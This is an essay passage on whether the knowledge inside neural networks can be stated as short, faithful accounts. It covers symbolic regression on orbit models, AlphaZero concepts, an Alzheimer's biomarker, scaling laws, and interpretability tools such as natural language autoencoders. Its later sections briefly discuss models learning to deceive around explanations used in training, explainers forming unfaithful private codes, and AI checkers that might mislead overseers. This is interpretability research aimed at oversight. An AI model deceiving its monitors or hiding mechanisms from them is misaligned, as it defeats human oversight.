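- The network works with the logarithms of distances, masses and forces. This turns Newton's law into a simple sum: log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r.
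- The formula search used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, preferred simple formulas, and had the distance r as a ready-made input.

The remaining task was to find how the force depends on the distance and the two masses. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

The data also made the task easier. They came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates positions from a model of the solar system that includes gravity and that astronomers have fitted to observations. Lemos and colleagues were therefore recovering a law from positions calculated partly from that law, with much less noise and far fewer gaps than the observations Kepler used.

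### A network that predicts orbits without the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave their network almost no help. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The transformer predicted the next position in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word, so they divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a word.

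The model's orbit predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems outside its training data. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

To test whether the transformer had also learned mechanics, Vafa and colleagues briefly retrained it to predict the force on a planet. If it was already using Newton's mechanics to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples, since the force is a simple function of masses and positions. But when they gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the force poorly at the other points.

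They then retrained it on about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to the forces it predicted. They did this for five random samples and got five formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Vafa and colleagues showed that the task was possible by comparing the transformer with a very simple method. This method had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples. A planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit, so they also included the true force at two moments in every test system.

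Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same retrained transformer, so a simpler explanation is that no short formula fits its predictions, and the search returns whatever happens to suit each sample. The five formulas are evidence that the transformer hasn't learned to calculate force, but we can probably learn nothing from them about how it predicts orbits.

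A small test of general-purpose language models had a similar result. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. They asked the models to predict the strength at the other positions, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

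Another of their experiments suggests that a network may instead keep just enough information for the task it was trained on. They trained networks on the board game Othello until nearly all the predicted moves were legal, then retrained one to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but many of its wrong boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Its original training had only required it to predict moves.

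### Which assumptions bring the force back?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to three missing assumptions, all much weaker than those Lemos and colleagues built in.

Because the transformer represented every interval of position as a separate word, intervals 3,000 and 3,001 were as unrelated before training as any other two. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear reading of its words recovered only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Fine detail was badly scrambled, which would make it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. Using the coordinates themselves, as continuous numbers, avoids this problem.

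But continuous predictions tend to drift. Each small error feeds into the next prediction, and the predicted planet eventually falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than networks that used intervals, whatever the amount of training data.

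The third assumption concerns memory. In Newton's mechanics, if the time steps are short, two positions are enough to predict the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves around a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its previous position was (0.9801, −0.1987) and it is now at (1, 0). Doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one gives (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration points towards the sun, so we subtract 0.04, the acceleration times the square of the time step, from the first number. This gives a predicted next position of (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

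Liu and colleagues trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input, and tested how well a weighted sum of each network's internal activity could reproduce various quantities.

| Past positions the network can see | Variation in the force recovered | Variation in the shape and direction of the ellipse recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

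The network's activity contained a precise record of the force when its memory was short, and of the planet's ellipse when its memory was long, as if the long-memory network had fitted Kepler's curve to the past positions and continued along it. The long-memory network also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

A network can fail a test for Newton's law and still have learned something that can be stated briefly. For example, "The planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus" is as readable as the law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues tested their transformer for forces, so they could have missed such an account, although nobody has shown that the transformer used ellipses.

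Liu and colleagues tried the repair only with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so they didn't examine how the force depends on mass. Limiting the network to two past positions also gives it a strong hint, because we know from Newton's theory that two are enough. Their test can find only quantities that someone has thought to look for, and they didn't extract a formula. They speculate, but didn't test, that the force-based network would work better in unfamiliar situations.

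### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A network's knowledge may not take the form of an equation. AlphaZero's networks, for example, hold far more information than the rules of chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and in any position it selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues searched for a direction in the network's activity along which every step of the selected line scores at least as high as the same step of the rejected lines. Many directions meet this condition, so they took the one whose components had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the components zero. The direction represents whatever the selected line has more of,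 such as active pieces.

Most of the concepts they found were no use for teaching. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts, because positions from human games could account for the dropped concepts about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

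Four grandmasters then each worked through puzzles based on three or four concepts. They first tried the puzzles without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
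| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages rest on very few puzzles. The first three players apparently had 12 in each round and the fourth had 16, so the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large rise, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. Such a group might have improved too, by learning to expect strange moves.

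The players' comments suggest that they did learn something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could immediately chase it away, then retreated. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the retreat square. But the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The same player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for this concept, and two out of four after the lesson. With another concept, which involved valuing space over material, a player found the right move before the lesson and missed it afterwards.

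Schut and colleagues left each concept as a list of numbers inside AlphaZero and a handful of examples. They never wrote the concepts down as rules, so each player had to work out the general idea. This is a real transfer of knowledge to people, but it didn't produce a short text that someone could read and apply. We also can't tell from this work how much of AlphaZero's strength the concepts account for. Chess may well have thousands of such ideas, each useful in a few positions, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

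### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, a network could help identify which measurement to look at. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a study of Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. The company trained it on human DNA, including fragments that circulate in the blood, and on methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects which genes are active. Prima Mente then added a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's disease.

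Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on those. But when Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features, nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier. It started with 2,478 measurements (seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome) and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. It tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate group and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

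| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are very wide because there were only 25 people. Fragment length probably does better than chance, but its interval overlaps heavily with methylation's, so the claim that it generalises better is still tentative. The final classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, which suggests it isn't just detecting any disease of the nervous system.

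Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Testing on a separate group reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Goodfire was validating the result in larger groups when it published, and describes the work as an early proof of concept.

The 11 measurements may also be a poor account of Pleiades. Goodfire judged the simple classifier by whether it matched people's diagnoses, and didn't report how often it agreed with Pleiades. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein measurements. A success rate isn't comparable with an AUROC, and these figures cover a different task, so we can't tell how much of the model's accuracy the simple classifier retains.

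### How do the cases compare?

| Recovered account | Was it already known? | Accuracy compared with the network | Outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law (Lemos and colleagues) | Yes | Higher | Held for three later years |
| Dark matter formula (Cranmer and colleagues) | No | Lower on familiar halos | Held for denser halos in the same simulation |
| Forces in a short-memory network (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No formula to compare | Not tested |
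| Chess concepts (Schut and colleagues) | Apparently not | Not measured | Players used some in new positions |
| Fragment length (Goodfire) | Not for Alzheimer's | Unclear | Better than chance in 25 people |

Only Newton's law has firm independent confirmation, and that came centuries before neural networks. The evidence for the dark matter formula, the chess concepts and the blood test comes from the teams that found them.

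The dark matter formula is the best evidence that a network can give back a short law that people didn't already have. But Cranmer and colleagues had good reason to expect a sum over pairs of halos, because gravity acts between pairs of objects. The chess and blood studies assumed less about the form of the answer, and their results were much less like laws.

This makes it hard to say why the physics cases worked. Perhaps networks usually contain short laws and researchers need the right assumptions to find them. Or perhaps physics is unusual in having short laws, in which case the same methods would find little in a network trained on proteins or text. To make progress, one group could generate data from a law it keeps secret, and another could train a network on that data and try to recover the law without knowing what kind of answer to expect.

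## If the account cannot be short, what could take its place?

Researchers recovered Newton's law from a network that predicted orbits, but much of what a large model has learned may not reduce to a law like that. To understand such a model, the people who build, use or regulate it could study how it learned instead of what it learned, use other machines to process an account too long for any person to read, or settle for general principles or an explanation of one part.

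### Explaining how a network learns

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn. They ask us to imagine giving a trained image recogniser to someone who doesn't know how training works. That person could use it for its existing task but for little else, whereas someone who knew how it was trained could adapt it to a different task.

They give neuroscientists the same advice. A brain's connections reflect a lifetime of experience, but human DNA, which sets up a brain that can learn, holds at most about 6 billion bits. That is still 750 megabytes, or 250,000 pages of text, so the limit alone doesn't guarantee a short account. Lillicrap and Kording expect the real figure to be much lower, because DNA is highly redundant and most of our roughly 20,000 genes probably don't carry information about the brain.

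In practice, a neuroscientist who records the activity of brain cells would ask which objective and architecture could have produced it. Someone mapping the brain's connections would study the large-scale layout, which genes probably specify, and worry less about exactly which cells connect. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had already suggested that brains learn by reducing something like a loss, which differs between parts of the brain and changes as a person develops. Later in 2019, Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, urged neuroscientists to organise their work around objectives, learning rules and architectures.

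A brain's recipe is hard to identify because several recipes could fit the same observations. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual activity almost equally well. We don't have to guess the recipe for an artificial network, because engineers wrote it.

### What a theory of learning can predict

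In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers are already assembling a theory of how networks learn. They call it learning mechanics, because it would describe how training moves a network through the space of possible parameters, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. They expect it to predict mostly totals and averages, as the gas laws do, rather than track every parameter.

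Lillicrap and Kording rejected the comparison between a gas and the computation a trained network performs. The comparison may still work for the network's average loss, because swapping two weights can change its output for a particular photograph while hardly affecting its average loss over a million photographs.

Scaling laws are the best-known example. The version that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 is

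L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

At the time, DeepMind had a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters. The formula predicted that a model a quarter of that size would do better if it trained on nearly five times as much text, which takes roughly the same amount of computing:

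| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants also predict an advantage for Chinchilla, though less than half as large. Five constants, fitted mostly to much smaller models, were enough to predict which of two very large models would be better.

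But nobody can yet explain why the exponents α and β have the values they do. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory reliably predicts them from the data and the architecture, so researchers have to measure them. Kepler's laws also came from measurements, and no theory explained them until Newton's.

Researchers have a better explanation for another regularity, in how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. Suppose the loss is a parabola with sharpness s, and a parameter is at position θ, measured from the bottom. One training step moves it to (1 − ηs)θ, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, a parameter that starts at 1 moves to −0.5 and then 0.25, so it approaches the bottom. With a sharpness of 25, it moves to −1.5 and then 2.25, getting further away each time. The boundary between approaching and moving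 away is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 20 here.

When each training step uses the whole dataset, a network's sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Above that value, the parameters swing back and forth. Because the real loss isn't a perfect parabola, these swings push the network back towards lower sharpness. Simon and colleagues show this pattern in three architectures trained on small photographs, each with several learning rates.

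The theory also saves engineers money. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, but theorists have worked out how to adjust the network's other settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then search for that rate on small, cheap models and use it for a large one.

### Does the recipe tell us what a model knows?

You can't work out from a predicted loss of 1.94 whether Chinchilla has learned when a particular museum was founded, or how it will answer a request for medical advice. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning on its own. They expect mechanistic interpretability to answer those questions, and think it relates to learning mechanics roughly as biology relates to physics.

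The complete recipe doesn't help either, because getting an answer from it means repeating the training. The laws of learning are short, readable and very useful for building models, but they don't faithfully describe any particular model.

Some research on learning comes closer to explaining individual outputs. Simon and colleagues mention methods that use the theory to estimate which training examples influenced an answer. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, such a method might identify the web page the model learned the date from. That could help explain the answer, but it wouldn't describe how the model stored or retrieved the date.

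Some researchers point to evidence that different networks learn similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases as models improve. If so, the structure of the data may largely determine what models learn, and a theory of the data could describe knowledge that many models share. That description might be simpler than a description of any one model. But the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and even a perfect account of what models have in common would leave out what is unique to each.

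### A ten-terabyte manual

Another option is to accept a long account. In April 2024, Lee Sharkey published *Sparsify: A mechanistic interpretability research agenda*, a plan for finding descriptions of networks that are as accurate as possible for their length. A commenter named Ryan replied that a full explanation probably can't be much shorter than the network. If so, a 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or roughly ten million books as long as *Moby-Dick*.

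Ryan thought that human concepts might make the manual a hundred times shorter, presumably because its writers could say "fur" without defining it. The manual would still be as long as 100,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*, or 33 million pages. Someone reading day and night at the speed Suzuki and Wang assumed would need about 200 years to finish it.

These are guesses, and a model's file size is a poor guide to the length of the shortest account. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the structure an optimally trained model has absorbed is about 1/280 the size of its file at 16 bits per parameter. For a 10-terabyte model, that would be about 36 gigabytes, which is less than Ryan's lower figure even without the help of human concepts. It would still fill 12 million pages, and they might not be readable.

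Another commenter, Erik, doubted that Sharkey's preferred tool, the sparse autoencoder, shortens descriptions, because its dictionary is large and it adds loss. Anyone willing to accept a higher loss could get a shorter description just by training a smaller model.

Sharkey replied that the account should describe what the network computes over a whole dataset, and that this computation is far larger than the network. For example, if a model with a trillion parameters reads 20 trillion tokens, there are about 2 × 10^25 parameter-token pairs. An account that explains each mechanism once, then refers back to it whenever it recurs, could be longer than the parameter file and still be far shorter than a full description of the computation. A smaller model that performed equally well would do just as much with the data, so there would be just as much to explain.

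This is a good reason not to judge an explanation only by comparing it with the parameter file. But Sharkey had no formal definition of the length of such an account, and Erik thought the difficulty was deciding what counts as a part. Choosing larger parts can make almost any description look shorter.

Sharkey found the 10-terabyte estimate reasonable, but expected AI systems to do most of the work. Ryan agreed that this was plausible and probably necessary. Nobody would have to write out the whole manual, since a system could produce the relevant pages when someone asked a question.

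Ryan still put the chance of complete success at about 5% before AI greatly speeds up research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Ryan also bet that modest improvements to sparse autoencoders would not produce short, understandable explanations that match the performance of a model trained with more than 75% of the original computing power. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 reached about 10%, and its features still needed labels.

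### How machines write explanations

AI systems have written explanations of other models for several years. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits Bills and colleagues (2023) with first automating the labelling of individual units, in the language model GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a label for each unit, then used only that label to predict how active the unit would be on each token of some text. The label's score depended on how well these predictions matched the unit's real activity. Researchers later automated the labelling of sparse autoencoder features too.

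A label describes one part of a model, so a user with a question would have to know which parts to look up. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. In one demonstration, they had trained a model to play a game of giving hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle's answers included both the aim of the game and the word.

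It is hard to know how an oracle arrives at such answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may use the activity to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from that text. Suppose a model is reading a letter from an angry customer, and an oracle reports that the model has detected the anger. The oracle might have reconstructed the letter and detected the anger itself.

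Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activity in English without needing a question. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) attributes them to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026). A verbalizer turns the model's activity at one point into an English description, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, but ordinary English replaces the list of features, so nobody has to label anything afterwards. Because training was unstable at first, both parts are first trained on activity paired with Claude's summaries of the text the model had just read.

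The descriptions can contain knowledge that a model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on three kinds of text: blog posts, excerpts from old books, and English essays by people with nine different native languages. The model had to judge the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language from either the text itself or descriptions of its own activity at four to eight random points in the text. It answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking that the researchers tried.

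In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the method to find out what further training had changed in a model, with mixed results. It could reveal the purpose of the extra training before the model had produced a single word, and it did better than a baseline that looked only at the model's outputs. But it did worse than the best existing methods at detecting harmful behaviour that had spread beyond the task in the extra training. In another test, they added and subtracted the activity for several words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the result but rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

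### How often are the explanations wrong?

These systems have no general error rate, because in most cases nobody knows the right answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that accurate rebuilding shows only that the description contains enough information for the reconstructor, not that the description is true. For example, a verbalizer might write "This is about Paris" whenever the model is processing a large number. If the reconstructor learns this pattern, it can rebuild the model's activity perfectly from a false sentence.

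In an artificial test where the researchers knew the truth, verbalizers and reconstructors that trained together consistently developed such private codes. The share of claims the reconstructor relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. The researchers also examined a publicly released system for a 7-billion-parameter model by reversing individual claims in its descriptions. They concluded that it passed the rebuilding test by conveying the gist, so a good score is little evidence that any particular claim is true.

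Longer training can make this worse. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details and more bad writing. A reader who judged the system by its usefulness would see steady progress and might trust the unsupported details too.

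Chen traces part of the problem to asking the reconstructor for a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activity that is always either −1 or 1, and another fits values spread in a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average squared error, so training doesn't favour a description that distinguishes them. Chen's alternative rewards descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activity. In three families of models, it was about as useful as the single-guess method and slowed the growth of invented details, though it didn't eliminate them.

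*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes the more drastic remedy of training the model under study so that simple measurements of its activity reveal known facts. This worked better than two obvious changes to the training of the verbalizer and reconstructor, both of which failed. But developers have to plan for checking when they build the model, and the measurements cover only the facts they chose in advance.

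### Who checks the explainer?

Researchers can test an explainer on models in which they have planted a secret, such as the word "tree". They can also swap one piece of a model's activity for another and see whether the explanation changes, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* does with its own method for phrases. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be describing that activity.

People can also check a random sample of answers. If 300 random answers contain no mistakes, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all answers are wrong. But 1% of a 33-million-page manual is 330,000 pages. Sampling also works only for answers that people can check. An explainer may be much less reliable on the others, as Claude was when Ahmed rearranged a classifier's outputs.

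A second AI system could check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes, especially if they trained on similar data. If either had a reason to mislead people, agreement between them would be even less reassuring. Simon and colleagues want a theory that people can read, partly because people will have to oversee AI systems unless we let the systems police themselves, and those people need an understanding that doesn't depend on the systems.

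A formal proof avoids this problem because a small, fixed program can check it, regardless of its length or author. People would need to check only the program and the statement being proved. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues are an early example, but only for very simple models. Nobody knows how to express the claim that a chatbot gives honest advice in a form that a program can check.

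A manual for machines would not be short, though it might be more faithful than a short account. It could also be very useful, because each answer can be short and readable. But people would have to take most of its faithfulness on trust, and the current error figures don't justify much trust.

### The engine and the rest of the car

Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop the method for splitting a network's parameters into components, thinks it is too early to worry about how long a complete explanation would be. He says he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A basic understanding of combustion engines would remove most of the mystery for the scholar, without a description of every plate and cable. Fuel burns in a closed space, and the hot gas expands and pushes a part that turns the wheels.

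Bushnaq would eventually like to be able to sketch a Python program that can talk, without using training to set its numbers. This is a much stricter test of understanding than knowing how to train a model. Karpathy's *microgpt* uses 200 lines of code to train a model to generate names, but someone who understood how the model does this should be able to write a name generator by hand, perhaps with a few rules about vowels and a table of common endings.

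Such a program would be short and readable, but it wouldn't be faithful to GPT-4, because it would contain hardly any of GPT-4's knowledge. Similarly, a driver can't use the principle of the combustion engine to work out why a particular Corolla pulls to the left.

The program may also not exist. One reader of Bushnaq's argument suspected that language models have no small set of key parts, and that any short sketch would be disappointing. Another suggested starting with models that write simple children's stories. Some of these models have only one or two layers and a few million parameters. A third reader guessed that translating one of them into code, which nobody in the discussion had tried, would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled instructions. At 16 bits per parameter, a story model with 21 million parameters takes up 42 megabytes, so if the guess is right, the translation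 would be no shorter than the model.

A researcher who worked on the compact proofs objected to the comparison with a blueprint, and argued that we should measure an explanation against a full record of every calculation the network performs on all its training text. The explanation helps us understand the network to the extent that it shortens this record. On this view, measuring it against a list of the network's parameters would be like measuring an explanation of driving against a list of the car's parts.

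The scholar would probably accept that a Corolla can move after learning how a spark forms, that petrol burns and expands, and what every part does at each moment. The scholar would still have trouble holding it all in mind at once. We already know the equivalent building blocks of a network, which are mostly additions and multiplications.

The two comparisons can give very different results, as they do for Gross and colleagues' models, which pick the largest of four numbers. The proof based on the full explanation takes about 2 million arithmetic operations, which is one 70-millionth of the 140 trillion needed to test every input, but looks very long as a summary of 8,300 parameters.

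This is a better measure of how much an explanation achieves, and it is close to Sharkey's reply to Erik. Bushnaq's engine is also more valuable by this measure, because one description of a combustion cycle covers millions of nearly identical moments in the life of a car. But the measure doesn't make an explanation easier to read. A person can remember only so much, and a 33-million-page manual is equally unreadable whether we compare it with a 10-terabyte file or with a record trillions of times longer.

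### Explaining only the part that matters

Sharkey thinks that how much of a network we need to explain depends on the purpose. To check a model for deception, it might be enough to identify the mechanisms that produce deception and detect when they are active, which could mean explaining only 0.0001% of the network. If the whole manual took 10 terabytes, this part would take 10 megabytes, or about 3,300 pages. If describing it in human concepts made it a hundred times shorter, it would take 33 pages.

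The percentage is Sharkey's illustration, not a measurement. Sharkey thinks we might need to explain almost everything for other purposes, such as making explanations that stay reliable even when developers use them in training. If training penalises a model whenever an explanation reveals deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the explanation doesn't cover, so any unexplained part could hide deception.

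An account of one part of a model can be short, readable and faithful to that part. It can't be used for most purposes other than the one its authors had in mind, and even that use depends on how well they can separate the part from the rest of the model. Car designers keep the brakes separate from the radio, but training doesn't have to keep deception separate from writing fiction or playing poker, which also involve saying things that aren't true.

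Researchers also have to find the relevant part before they can explain it. They could start with known cases of a model lying and look for mechanisms that are active only then. This might give them a useful way to detect similar lies. They would still have to examine the remaining 99.9999% of the network, at least roughly, to show that it contains no other mechanism for deception. That would again require either a very long manual or machines that people have reason to trust.

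## Can a model with no short description serve as a scientific theory?

An unreadably long account of what a network has learned is a practical nuisance for an engineer. A scientist who trains a network on planets, cells or sentences may also worry that the network doesn't count as a theory if nobody can state what it has learned. Whether it counts depends partly on whether a theory has to compress the data it explains.

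### Does science have to compress its data?

Kepler's laws are far shorter than Brahe's observations. On one philosophical view, if someone compressed every observation as far as possible, the rules for reconstructing the observations would be the laws of nature. However, *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (Wheeler, 2019) points to three kinds of evidence that the universe as a whole can't be compressed, one of which is the practice of science.

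The philosopher James McAllister had made a similar claim about data in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003). Every measurement depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern, so McAllister concludes that data sets are incompressible, like records of coin flips. On this view, a law picks out a pattern that the data show with a certain amount of noise, rather than compressing the data.

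Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied that data sets can be compressed. Suppose someone measures how far the falling ball has dropped at a thousand known times, to the nearest millimetre, with random errors of about a centimetre. There are about 44,100 possible distances, so each measurement takes 15.4 bits to write down. Someone who has the formula needs to record only how far each measurement differs from the prediction, which takes about 5.4 bits. McAllister is right that the errors can't be compressed, but the whole data set still shrinks by almost two-thirds.

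If the observer records the same measurements to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre, each takes 25.4 bits without the formula and 15.3 with it. The formula still saves 10 bits per measurement, but that is now only 40% of the total. Enough meaningless decimal places would make the data almost incompressible without making the law any worse, so the proportion saved is a poor measure of a law's value.

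Twardy, Gardner and Dowe used a method called minimum message length. Like the two-part code behind epiplexity, it adds the length of the theory to the length of the data encoded with its help:

−log₂ P(theory) − log₂ P(data | theory)

P(theory) is the theory's probability before seeing the data, and P(data | theory) is the probability the theory gives to the data. By Bayes' rule, the theory with the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data. McAllister (2005) published a rejoinder, *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*.

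This kind of compression doesn't require the theory itself to be short. A theory that saves 10 bits on each of a trillion measurements can be a trillion bits long and still shorten the combined length of theory and data by nine trillion bits. So even if science has to compress its data, large models could still qualify as theories.

### Patterns with exceptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses compression to decide when a pattern is real. His examples are frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars, but some dots have the wrong colour. Transmitting a frame by giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits.

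The alternative is to describe the bars and list the exceptions. With nine wrong dots, the list takes about 90 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, which still leaves room for a brief description of the bars. With half of them wrong at random, this method saves no bits. Dennett defines a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full data, whether or not anyone can find that description.

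If we don't care which dots are wrong, we can leave out the list and just say "bars, with 25% noise". Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. If both allow for their errors when choosing bets, both can get rich. Jones may do better, because he can place bets faster. Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of the patterns is real.

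So a short account of a model can describe something real even if it is often wrong and a longer account is more accurate. But anyone who offers a short account should state its error rate, just as Jones has to allow for his when he chooses his bets.

A large language model also passes Dennett's test as a description of text. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 27 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens could encode those tokens in about 2.9 trillion bits. Storing the parameters would take another 0.4 trillion. Without the model, encoding each token as a choice from a list of 32,000 would take 15 trillion bits. The model has therefore captured real patterns, although nobody can read them. But an ordinary compression program would also shorten the text, and few people would call the program a theory of language.

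### Norvig's answer to Chomsky

Noam Chomsky founded generative linguistics, which looks for the mental rules that produce the sentences of a language. At a symposium in 2011, he complained that researchers who built statistical models of language counted merely approximating "unanalyzed data" as a success. He said he knew of no similar notion of success in the history of science.

Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Google, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that accurate description has always been a large part of science. He thinks engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model gets something right about the world. He also warns that simple rules can be appealing but wrong.

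One of Norvig's examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English text, "ie" is almost four times as common as "ei", so "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. After C, "ie" is still nearly three times as common, as in "science", "society" and "ancient", so adding "except after C" lowers the accuracy to 75%. Norvig says that a table of four-letter sequences or whole words could be ten times more accurate. He concedes that such a table would give no concise insight into how spelling works, and that this would require a model that represents sounds, syllables and the languages words come from.

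Norvig also asks how many handshakes take place when each of n judges shakes hands with every other. The answer is n(n − 1)/2. The US Supreme Court has nine judges, so a table with ten entries, for zero to nine judges, is just as accurate. Norvig considers the formula and the table the same theory because they give the same answer in every case that can arise, and he says we prefer one to the other only for reasons besides accuracy.

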